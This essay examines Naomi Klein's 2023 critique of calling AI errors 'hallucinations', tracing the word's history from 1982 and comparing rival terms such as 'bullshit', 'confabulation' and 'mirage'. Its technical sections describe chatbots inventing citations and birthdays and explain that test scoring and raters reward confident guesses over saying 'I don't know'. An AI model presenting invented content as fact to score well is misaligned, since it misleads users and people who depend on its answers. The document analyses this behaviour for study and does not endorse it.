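# Naomi Klein's critique of the word "hallucination" for AI errors

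## How "hallucination" became the word for AI errors, 1982 to 2022

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination, or more neutrally a fabrication, is false or invented content that a program presents as fact. The term is mostly used for errors by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In May 2023 the Canadian writer and activist Naomi Klein attacked the term in a Guardian essay, "AI Machines Aren't 'Hallucinating.' But Their Makers Are". Klein argued that the word flatters the machines, and that the real hallucinations are the utopian promises of the companies and executives behind them. Computer scientists had by then used the term for about forty years, in two quite different senses.

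In the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich who had studied physics for her doctorate, asked the chatbot about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up. According to *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR carried by WHYY, the answer was so specific and its citations so plausible that Kubacka checked whether the phenomenon existed after all. It didn't, and neither did the cited papers, which were attributed to well-known physicists.

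Invented references of this kind are still common. Naddaf and Quill reported in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026) that a Nature analysis suggests tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI. Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, calls them "Frankenstein" citations because they often combine fragments of genuine publications (excerpted in Longreads, 2026).

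### Why a language model fabricates

A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and one of them is added to the end of the text. No step checks the result against the world unless the developers attach something like a search tool. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers adjust it until its probabilities resemble the patterns in a huge collection of text.

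This stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the collection were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove it by comparing the writing of true statements with a simpler job, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Their imaginary test consists half of true statements from the training text and half of random false ones. Any language model can take the test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Suppose that a model wrongly accepts a tenth of the false statements. Each of them then has a probability above 1/E, so together they have at least a tenth of the model's total probability, and the model will write one of them at least a tenth of the time. Since false statements make up only half of the test, that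 tenth counts as a sorting error of a twentieth. This is where the 2 comes from in the general result:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

The last two terms account for the opposite mistake, rating true statements too low. V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the chosen threshold. Both terms are small in the cases that matter. For example, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so V/E is tiny. The usual training method pushes δ towards zero.

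Birthdays are the paper's main example because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from millions of examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in the training text. Errors are more likely with facts that appear once or never. According to the paper, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to fabricate at least 20% of birthdays. This draws on a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, which uses the share of things that occur exactly once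 in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Kubacka's citations look like the same effect. The names of famous physicists and the general style of physics titles are common in the training text, but the pairing of a particular name with an exact title is rare.

A model could still say "I don't know", and developers try to teach it to do so in a second stage, called post-training. According to Kalai and colleagues, this is difficult because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence level t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right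 then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a confidence level of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right scores better on average by declining to answer.

Human raters add to the pressure that tests create. Developers also train models on raters' judgments, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

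Researchers disagree about whether fabrications can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the scoring explanation alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate. The dispute seems to depend largely on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. If it doesn't, fabrications are partly the fault of people who chose what to reward, which matters for Klein's effort to focus on the makers rather than the machines.

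OpenAI's competitor Anthropic studied the same behaviour in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). In experiments on a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers identified internal signals that correspond to concepts and traced how they strengthen or suppress one another. They were surprised to find that Claude declines to answer by default, because a circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" stays on unless a signal for a familiar person or thing switches it off. Claude answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" signal for Batkin, the model answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

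The same thing can happen without any interference, when a name is familiar but the model has little else to go on. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not work on. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" signals, and when the researchers damped these, the model eventually declined to answer. So in this model at least, fabrication is partly a failure to decline. It is less clear how much of the behavior the circuit explains, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and the researchers often had to change the signals by large amounts to get an effect.

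### Mistakes and visions

Neither explanation involves perception. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, as when a patient who is awake hears a voice though no one has spoken. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) note in *AI Hallucinations* that some computer scientists have cited this definition to defend their use of the word. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but concede that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". They prefer another human comparison, a student who bluffs in an exam.

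The oldest English meaning of "hallucinate" fits chatbots better than the medical one. The word comes from a Latin verb that meant to wander in mind or talk idly, and when it entered English in the 1500s it meant to be mistaken. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), a post on an English-usage blog, found it in a satirical broadside of 1540, whose author worried that a careless reader might stumble or "hallucinate" in his learned prose. For a few decades in the seventeenth century it could also mean to deceive. The sense of seeing what isn't there dates from 1646, when the physician Thomas Browne used "hallucination" for vision that receives its objects wrongly. That became the main meaning, and it is how most people now understand the word when it is applied to a chatbot.

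### A fault in text, a method in images

The computing sense goes back at least to 1982. Tait's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, described a program called Scrabble that wrote short summaries. Scrabble, like an earlier Yale program called FRUMP, worked from expectations. Its designer supplied bundles of predictions about what texts on a given topic would contain, and the program looked for the bundle that matched. Tait's conference paper from the same year, *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, gives the example of Jack, who takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" calls up three bundles, for eating in a restaurant, shopping in a supermarket and cooking in a kitchen. The program drops the restaurant bundle after the first sentence and the kitchen bundle after the third.

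A program that settled on the kitchen too soon might report a meal that nobody cooked. Tait had seen FRUMP make mistakes like this and called the problem "the hallucination of matches". The program had found in its input "a text which fits its expectations, regardless of what the input text actually says". The quotation comes from *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024), an essay by a scholar of science fiction and media who went back to the early papers. Tait was bothered most that the program gave no sign of difficulty. Tait thought it would probably be better for the program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. Kalai and colleagues recommended much the same thing forty-three years later.

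In image processing, the word referred to an intended result rather than an error. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to clean up smudged fingerprints so that computers could match them. (Some histories date this thesis to 1985 and others to 1986. Its title page shows that Mjolsness submitted it to the California Institute of Technology on 2 September 1985, and that the degree year is 1986.) Mjolsness planned first to build a network that turned random input into clean patterns resembling fingerprints, then to modify it so that a real, noisy print came out as a clean print close to the original. "Hallucination" was the name of the first stage, in which the network was meant to produce ridges that were not in the input.

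The term may be older. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023) traces it to 1970s models of biological neurons but doesn't name a paper, so Tait's and Mjolsness's are still the earliest uses that a reader can check.

The best-known work in this line is about faces. Surveillance cameras film a wide area from far away, so a face may cover only a few pixels. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (1999) had a program learn from frontal photographs how light and dark usually change across a face, then used it to enlarge small pictures to as many as 64 times the original number of pixels. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote, and they repeated the sentence in a conference paper the following year. They used the word for what the system did when it worked well. The program makes any picture it receives look more like a face, whether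 or not the new detail matches the real person.

This second sense, from image processing, is arguably closer to how a language model operates. A model does the same kind of computation when it gives Einstein's birthday correctly as when it gives Kalai's wrongly. Pearson prefers this sense because it covers the whole output and not only the false part, but the public use of the word came from the other sense.

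### From translation to ChatGPT

The word later acquired a negative sense even in computer vision. Maleki and colleagues describe how researchers who first treated hallucination as an asset came to apply the word to image-captioning and object-detection systems that reported objects that weren't there. In 2015 Karpathy, soon to be a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that a language model could "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. The Wall Street Journal's language columnist Ben Zimmer, among others, has presented this post as the origin of the AI sense, but that sense is about three decades older.

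Research on machine translation made "hallucination" a standard word for a fault. Older translation programs tended to produce clumsy sentences when they failed, whereas the neural networks that replaced them could produce a smooth sentence unrelated to the original. Histories disagree about who first called this hallucination. Some credit researchers at Google in 2017. Maleki and colleagues point to Koehn and Knowles, who that year described translations that were fluent but entirely unrelated to the input, which later writers took as an account of hallucination. AI researchers working with Google certainly used the word in a 2018 conference paper, where they warned that even occasional hallucinations might make users lose trust in a system or leave them falsely confident in a very wrong translation. Pearson notices that they mention the loss of trust first. Even so, they treated hallucination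 as a defect to worry about, and the word's long history before their paper is Pearson's main evidence against the suspicion, which Klein shares in her essay, that the industry adopted the word because it was useful for hype.

Companies then began to use the word in warnings to users. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it cautioned that the system was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". In November 2022 it put a similar notice on Galactica, a model offered as a tool for scientists. Critics complained that Galactica produced biased and nonsensical text, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration within three days. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. In its story about Kubacka's electromagnon, NPR said that scientists called such output "hallucinations", and on 10 January 2023 the New York Times explained the term with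 the example of a chatbot that might claim Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk.

The word spread without an agreed meaning. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for the years 2013 to 2023 and found 333 publications that defined AI hallucination. Hardly any from outside computer science were older than ChatGPT. Some publications defined a hallucination as a translation unrelated to its source, others as a summary that contradicted the document, and others as any confident but false answer.

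## Klein's argument of May 2023

Naomi Klein is known for *The Shock Doctrine* and *This Changes Everything*, books about corporate power and the climate. Her best-known idea is "disaster capitalism", which David Remnick summarized in WNYC Studios' *Naomi Klein Speaks with Jia Tolentino about “Doppelganger”* as the claim that big business will exploit any severe disruption to take over more of people's lives. This account of her Guardian essay relies on published discussions that quote and summarize it. Secondhand quotations of Klein need some care, since Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026) had to correct one that turned out to be AI-generated, but the most important passages below appear in more than one discussion.

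Her argument has five steps:

1. Companies could have called chatbot errors "glitches" or "algorithmic junk".
2. They call them hallucinations instead, a word that belongs to the human mind and has links to psychedelic and mystical experience.
3. The word therefore admits a fault while feeding the belief that engineers are bringing a new kind of mind into being.
4. It fits the makers better than the machines, because they promise an end to poverty, a solved climate and lives of leisure.
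5. In an economy built to extract profit, AI is much more likely to dispossess people than to deliver any of this.

Steps 1 to 3 make a claim about a word, and steps 4 and 5 make a claim about promises.

### The claim about the word

Klein's alternatives are plainer than "hallucination", but they may not be more accurate. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) sort computer errors by their causes. Hardware can fail, and software can have bugs that make it run in unintended ways. A fabrication usually involves neither, because the program is running as designed, so Pantsar and Fabry prefer the bland word "issue". "Glitch" suggests a brief malfunction in a machine that otherwise works properly, so an AI company might be happy with it. "Algorithmic junk" avoids that suggestion but is too vague to distinguish an invented citation from a garbled sentence. Still,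 the first step of Klein's argument requires only that words from outside psychology were available, and "error" or "false statement" would have been adequate.

Nobody disputes that "hallucination" comes from talk about the human mind, but the psychedelic and mystical part of the second step has less support. *AI's Greatest Lie* (Romero, 2023), a newsletter essay that appeared within days of Klein's, mentions only human psychology. *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (Murrell, 2023), a summary on a technology blog, reports that Klein thought AI's advocates chose a "very human and mystical term". *tech ceos are hallucinating* (curtismchale.ca, 2023), a personal blog post, quotes Klein speaking for "those of us who are not currently tripping", but that joke is about AI's makers.

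The association exists in the wider culture. In the essay *LSD*, the anthropologist Farman (2025) cites the French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne-Dominique Esquirol, whose 1838 definition of hallucination has lasted in medicine. Esquirol called a person who hallucinates a "visionary" because they see things that aren't there, but the word is now praise for someone who imagines what doesn't exist yet. In the 1960s the counterculture came to value hallucinations for loosening people's hold on ordinary reality, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Kary Mullis credited them with inspiring some of his breakthroughs.

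Silicon Valley has roots in that counterculture. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen trace its beliefs to a Californian mixture of lifestyle and spiritual experiments, and note that experts still invoke magic to describe how AI works. Erik Davis, in Techgnosis' *Burning Shore*, hears the psychedelic meaning in the AI term itself and mentions it alongside the rock critic's cliché of comparing one band to another "on acid". *Leveraging psychedelic neuroscience to boost human creativity using artificial intelligence* proposes that generative AI may help people think creatively in something like the way psychedelics do, by disrupting their habits of thought.

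So the word can have a flattering meaning, but also an unflattering one. Pantsar and Fabry point out that hallucinations can also be a symptom of schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. A company that wanted its product to sound impressive could surely find a kinder comparison. This is probably the weakest part of Klein's argument, but she doesn't need it, because her third step depends only on the word's link to the mind.

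Only something that can perceive can hallucinate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, notes that the word can suggest that the system had some grasp of reality and then lost it. This suggestion is difficult to contradict in ordinary conversation. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that someone who objects that language models do not hallucinate will usually be heard as claiming, falsely, that models don't make things up. The objector has to explain the psychological meaning, the AI meaning and the difference between them, whereas the statement that models do hallucinate goes unchallenged.

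Kuhn (2025), in *Anthropomorphization Cedes Ground to Artificial Intelligence & LLM Ballyhoo*, reaches a conclusion close to Klein's. Kuhn thinks human comparisons that criticize AI are more dangerous than those that praise it, and that "hallucination" is the worst of them because it casts programmers as doctors who heal sick programs.

It is harder to show that the word changes what people believe. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) is the sort of paper we would expect if Klein's third step were right. It compares fabrications with optical illusions and false memories, and discusses whether developers should make AI hallucinate better, more like the brain, rather than only trying to stop it. But researchers were modeling artificial neurons on real ones long before chatbots, so the word may have had little to do with the comparison. Words also lose their implications with use. Few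 people who talk about a computer virus think that the computer is alive. LaCroix and colleagues cite headlines, including one about an executive's claim that AI models hallucinate less than humans. These show that the comparison circulates, but not what readers conclude from it. A survey or an experiment would be better evidence.

### Pearson's objection

The most careful criticism of the essay comes from Pearson, who calls it excellent and shares Klein's distrust of the industry, but found her approach so satisfying that confirmation bias seemed a likely explanation. Klein writes that "hallucinate" is the term that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI have "settled on". Pearson says this claim, like most criticism of the word from the left, contains an unstated inference that because the word is very useful for mystifying AI, its usefulness must have been a key reason people adopted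 it as they developed the technology. Pearson calls this a conspiracy theory.

The inference is poor because people often exploit words they had no part in making. It also assumes a great deal of self-awareness and cynical planning by the researchers who developed the technology. The word's history counts against it too. Tait used "hallucination" in 1982 to complain about a program's failure, and researchers in image processing used it for an effect they wanted. Neither use looks like early marketing. Pearson grants that the word has been very useful to people selling AI, but thinks they found it already in use.

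This refutes the idea that someone coined the word for hype, but Klein probably did not hold that idea. Settling on a word means choosing among existing options, so the motives that matter for her argument are those of the companies that explained fabrications to the public between about 2021 and 2023. Tait's motives are not evidence of theirs. However, Pearson was not alone in reading an accusation into the essay. Murrell also took Klein to mean that AI's advocates chose the word to perpetuate a myth.

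OpenAI had recognized the problem with the term about two months before Klein's essay. Its technical report on GPT-4, first released in March 2023, described the model's tendency to "hallucinate". In a footnote that Pantsar and Fabry quote, OpenAI conceded that the term may suggest anthropomorphization, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human, and that this could cause harm or give people wrong ideas about how the model learns. It used the term anyway. This does not show that OpenAI welcomed the effect, since the word was already standard in research and a company set on misleading its readers would have had little reason to print the warning.

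LaCroix and colleagues would probably be less reassured by the footnote. They describe a similar disclaimer in another AI paper as "telling", because it lets researchers keep the force of psychological words while denying that they mean them literally. They call the general practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a word with a narrow technical definition and a richer everyday meaning, benefits from the everyday meaning, and can retreat to the definition if anyone objects. With "hallucination", the speaker can say that the word only refers to a kind of statistical error.

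This gives Klein a good reply to Pearson, because LaCroix and colleagues do not require an intention to deceive. They call an ambiguity strategic if its misleading effects are foreseeable, if different audiences understand the word differently, and if institutions reward people for using it. Such a word can help a researcher signal novelty, give a journalist a better story and make a startup sound more promising to investors, even if all of them are sincere.

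If Klein is describing an effect, her third step still holds, because using the word can both acknowledge a fault and reinforce a myth, whatever Tait meant by it. But she can't claim that the companies picked the word for that purpose, only that they benefit from a word they inherited and have little reason to drop. Since intentions don't matter on this reading, her case depends entirely on how the word affects people who hear it, and headlines are weak evidence of that.

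Pearson's question about origins has a different answer for "artificial intelligence". According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy coined the phrase in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. Romero extended Klein's argument to this phrase. He thought it was probably the least accurate name the field could have had, and the reason for the field's success.

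### The claim about the promises

Klein then argues that the people hallucinating are "the tech CEOs who unleashed" AI systems, "along with a phalanx of their fans". Murrell lists four of these hallucinations: that AI will solve the climate crisis, that it will help politicians and officials make wiser decisions, that the public can trust tech giants not to break the world, and that AI will free people from drudgery.

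Most of Klein's answers are about power rather than technology. She expects AI to make the climate crisis worse. She argues that wiser advice is of little use if the people in power do not base their decisions on the common good, and that the tech giants have already shown that they don't deserve trust. In her view, people who lose their jobs to algorithms would escape drudgery but also lose their wages, and they have no safety net.

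According to Murrell, Klein concedes that AI could help to end poverty, eliminate disease and reverse climate change in a society organized around human well-being and the protection of the planet. But she argues that the existing system "is built to maximize the extraction of wealth and profit", and that in this system AI is more likely to become "a fearsome tool of further dispossession and despoilation". Her prediction therefore depends on whether she is right about the economy, and a more capable model would not refute it.

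Her evidence for that is mostly precedent. Murrell's summary mentions Google's book-scanning project, Uber's disruption of the taxi business and Facebook's mishandling of user data, all of which went so far so fast that regulators gave in. Klein sees the same thing happening with AI training material. She suggests that the utopian promises are cover stories for what may be "the largest and most consequential theft in human history". She says the richest companies are taking all the human knowledge they can copy online and walling it off inside products, many of which compete with the people whose work went into them. One of her examples is the living artist whose pictures are used to train an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which can then produce imitations that earn the artist nothing.

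The precedents are decent evidence that technology companies act first and ask permission later, but weaker evidence that most people will end up worse off. Millions of people use services that began by ignoring the rules, and some of them benefit even if taxi drivers lose. The outcome also depends on what governments do. Murrell finds some hope in measures that AI ethics experts had proposed to regulators, which would be pointless if the outcome were already settled.

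Strictly speaking, "hallucination" is also the wrong word for the makers, because a mistaken belief about the future is not a perception. The nearest psychiatric term is "delusion", which the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, defines as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence (quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*).

Under the manual's definition, which *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* uses, an optimistic forecast made in 2023 would hardly count even as a delusion, because most of any conflicting evidence was still to come.

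A more serious difficulty is that Klein calls the promises both hallucinations and cover stories. People who hallucinate usually believe what they see, while people who tell a cover story are hiding something. She could answer that executives sincerely believe in the utopia and that their belief happens to protect their business, but she would then again be describing effects instead of motives. She may not have been firmly committed to the cover story idea, since she introduced it as "one hypothesis".

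### Whether the two claims need each other

One can accept either claim and reject the other. Juliani, in *Large Language Models Don’t “Hallucinate”*, dislikes the word for much the same reason as Klein, that it encourages the mistaken idea that chatbots are or could become sentient. But Juliani complains that this idea distracts from AI's "real promises" as well as its real risks. Someone might also consider "hallucination" an acceptable technical term and still expect AI to enrich its owners at everyone else's expense.

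Among early readers, Romero admired how Klein turned the word against the industry. He admitted that he had used such words carelessly himself, and left readers to judge her politics for themselves. The post on curtismchale.ca focused more on the promises made for AI. Its author agreed that AI's proponents were the ones hallucinating, and doubted that most new technology brings any concrete benefit.

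The two claims may be causally linked. The word "hallucination" could make the promises more persuasive, because someone who thinks a superhuman mind is on its way will find it easier to believe that it will solve the climate crisis. Any such effect is probably small, though, since executives can promise an end to poverty without mentioning hallucinations and would presumably keep doing so if everyone said "error" instead.

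Klein links the essay's claims with a play on words that reuses the metaphor she rejects. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a related point from Gunkel and Coghlan, that critics who prefer to say chatbots "bullshit" still describe machines in human terms, which many of these critics think people should stop doing. This charge does not quite apply to Klein, because she uses the word "hallucination" for people, who can hallucinate. *Hallucinating with AI* also applies the word to people, but to users who form false beliefs through their conversations with chatbots, and it presents this as more than a metaphor. Front Porch Republic's *Hashish and the Very ai* (2026) is closer to Klein's joke about tripping, since it compares AI's enthusiasts to people who take drugs for spiritual insight.

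Klein's reuse of the word seems deliberate, and it helps her argument. Saying that a program hallucinates credits it with a mind, because only something with a mind can lose touch with reality, while saying the same of a chief executive is an insult. Readers can get the joke only if they still think of the word's psychological meaning, so the joke's success is evidence that technical use had not erased that meaning. The evidence is weak, because Klein's title prompts readers to think of it.

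Pantsar and Fabry cite an earlier objection by Østergaard and Nielbo that "hallucination" is a highly stigmatizing metaphor when applied to AI. The same objection applies to Klein's joke, which uses the word to mock executives. The joke also doesn't show that the promises are false. For that, Klein has to rely on her arguments about energy, jobs and ownership, which would be just as strong if she had called the promises mistakes.

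## Other critics and the words they prefer, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, a month before Klein's essay, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argued in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* that "bullshitting" describes chatbots better. Philosophers, psychiatrists and a writing teacher have since criticized the word too. Most of these critics agree with Klein that a language model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive. They disagree about what else is wrong with the word, and therefore about what should replace it.

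### Indifference to truth

Bergstrom and Ogbunu object to "hallucination" because it describes a malfunction. They argue that ChatGPT is not malfunctioning when it gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, because its makers designed it to produce plausible replies and to guess when its training text doesn't supply an answer. They prefer "bullshit," a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He distinguished the liar, who knows the truth and leads people away from it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care about the truth.

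Bergstrom and Ogbunu address the objection that not caring is also a state of mind. They reply that somebody must intend to impress or persuade, but it needn't be the machine. In their view, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to persuade people without taking care that its output is true. Bergstrom and Ogbunu were therefore blaming the makers a month before Klein did, though for careless design rather than utopian promises.

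The academic debate began with "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater. According to Wyatt's talk *Output first*, they distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They think language models produce at least the soft kind, and perhaps the hard kind if it makes sense to say the models have intentions. In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

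Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) attack this last claim. Wyatt illustrates their objection with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a philosophical theory of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude writes a referee's report on a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues must call both bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan also point out that developers train many models to give correct answers, and that these models seem to track the truth to some extent. Besides, a human bullshitter could care about the truth, but it is doubtful that a model could.

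*Hallucinating with AI* reports that Gunkel and Coghlan defend metaphorical language and find "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt than Frankfurt's "bullshit". If people do use "bullshit", Gunkel and Coghlan would rather they apply it to bad output than to a speaker's attitude. Wyatt develops this into a definition by which a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This avoids speculation about a chatbot's mind, but the definition is too broad. It includes a wrong reference that a careful librarian gives in good faith, which few people would call bullshit. Frankfurt's version at least offered an explanation of why the false statement appeared.

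Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes a middle position, arguing that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. It seems right to judge each system separately. The circuit that makes Claude decline questions about unfamiliar names checks familiarity rather than truth, so it probably doesn't meet Fisher's standard. A chatbot that looks up an article before citing it comes closer.

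Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to "bullshit" as a blanket moral judgment and wants memorable names for particular kinds of bad output. "Hallucination" is also too broad. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points out that it covers missing source material, unclear prompts, tampering with training data, and plausible text that nobody verified. Each of these needs a different remedy.

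### The wrong disorder

Clinicians have objected that the word is inaccurate and may harm patients. According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and his co-author argued in a leading schizophrenia journal that a hallucination occurs without a stimulus, whereas a chatbot's errors come from its data and prompts. The pair also argued that naming a software fault after a symptom of schizophrenia may undermine efforts to reduce the stigma of mental illness. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share the concern about stigma in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, and extend it to AI systems themselves. They prefer "AI misinformation", which doesn't stigmatize patients but also covers false stories that people deliberately use AI to write.

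"Confabulation" has more support. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give three reasons for its popularity: it does not imply that a model has senses, it is more considerate of people with mental disorders, and it describes something healthy people also do when they fill gaps in their memory. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, consider it the better metaphor and hope it will also suggest new directions for research.

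The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the clinical definition that Sui and colleagues quote calls confabulation "a neuropsychiatric disorder". The word therefore associates AI errors with a different group of patients. Bergstrom and Ogbunu concede that it fits better than "hallucination", since a model fills in gaps in its training text, but they reject it because it still describes a malfunction.

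Sui and colleagues also argue that confabulation has some value, because false answers resemble stories, and people use stories to make sense of things. They trained a program to score how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and ran it on three collections of conversational replies. False replies scored higher on average in all three, but the gap was about 0.10 in two of them and only 0.02 in the third. People wrote the replies in one of the two collections with the larger gap, and the other mixed human and machine writing. ChatGPT wrote all the false replies in the third. The finding may therefore reflect how people embellish more than how chatbots do.

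"Confabulation" also has a narrower technical use, which *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* credits to Farquhar and colleagues. They apply it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change when someone repeats the question. DeepSeek's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would count, but the same false date every time would not. This is probably the most useful version of the term, because anyone can test for it by asking again. But it covers only some fabrications, so it can't replace "hallucination".

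Some in medicine want to keep the comparison. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that filling gaps is fundamental to human perception and memory, and that theories of mental illness and its treatment might help developers reduce errors. Psychiatrists might also learn from manipulating models in ways they could never manipulate patients.

### Mirages

Anna Mills, who teaches college writing, and Nate Angell propose "mirage", because it attributes the misperception to the person using the AI rather than to the AI. The Tech Humanist Show presents the word as empowering human users instead of making the technology seem almost sentient. On the podcast AI lab by information labs, Angell defended keeping a separate word for incorrect outputs, rather than "dumping all its outputs into one big undifferentiated basket". Hicks and colleagues, by contrast, want a word that also covers a chatbot's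 true statements.

The word "mirage" was chosen to keep perception on the human side, but it soon came to describe what the machine perceives. In the same remark, Angell spoke of occasions "when an AI mirages", which makes the mirage something the machine does. *MIRAGE* (2026) also treats the machine as the perceiver. Its researchers asked AI models questions about pictures without supplying any pictures, and counted how often the models described what was in them without expressing doubt. When the prompt included extra instructions of a kind common in such tests, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time. The paper defines a mirage as the unreal image "imagined by the model", and one of its headings states that AI sees mirages.

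### Doing without mental words

Pantsar and Fabry reject "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting". They use a theory on which a metaphor succeeds if understanding one thing helps us understand another. It can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, or because the thing meant to be familiar is itself obscure. "Life is hell" fails for the third reason, since most people understand life better than hell. The dispute over what counts as bullshit suggests that "bullshitting" has the same problem. They ask what we would lose if we stopped using mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

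In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler doubts that there is one true metaphor, because different metaphors bring out different features of the problem. She would say that we might lose several partial views of it by settling on one, and she would judge each metaphor by how well it helps people understand the dangers.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, are stricter than Pantsar and Fabry. They object even to saying that a system "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes", a word Pantsar and Fabry use in their title. They model their objection on a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he ought to prove. He said the programmer should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

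Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system to do, and saying what it is "good for" rather than "good at". They admit that this may feel awkward at first. The approach works well enough for a single invented citation, but it becomes difficult when researchers need to explain why a model answers one question and declines another. "Declines" is also a human verb, and replacing it with a mechanical description would take a paragraph.

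### Two meanings at once

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni come closest to Klein's claim about the word. Their charge of "glosslighting" also covers "reasoning", "agent", "alignment" and many other terms. In Klein's account, "the model hallucinates" admits a fault and implies a mind at the same time. LaCroix and colleagues instead describe a sequence in which the audience first takes a word in its everyday sense, and the speaker offers the technical definition only if somebody objects.

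The charge from LaCroix and colleagues is harder to answer than Klein's. A company could answer Klein by stating clearly that its models have no minds, as OpenAI nearly did in its GPT-4 footnote. LaCroix and colleagues argue that scare quotes and footnotes do not relieve researchers of responsibility. If a misleading interpretation is practically guaranteed, they say, continuing to use the term is a form of "wilful disregard", whatever the speaker intends.

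They also cite evidence of a commercial incentive that could support Klein's argument. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might benefit from marketing to them. This suggests that companies have little to gain from explaining their products better, though it doesn't show that any particular word keeps people ignorant.

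Still, "hallucination" is an awkward example of glosslighting, because its everyday sense is much less flattering than that of "reasoning" or "agent". One headline that LaCroix and colleagues quote says that AI's hallucinations are getting worse, which is bad publicity for the industry. The word can help the industry only if the benefit of implying that AI has a mind outweighs the embarrassment of implying that the mind is disturbed. Klein's argument depends on the same assumption, and neither she nor LaCroix and colleagues test it.

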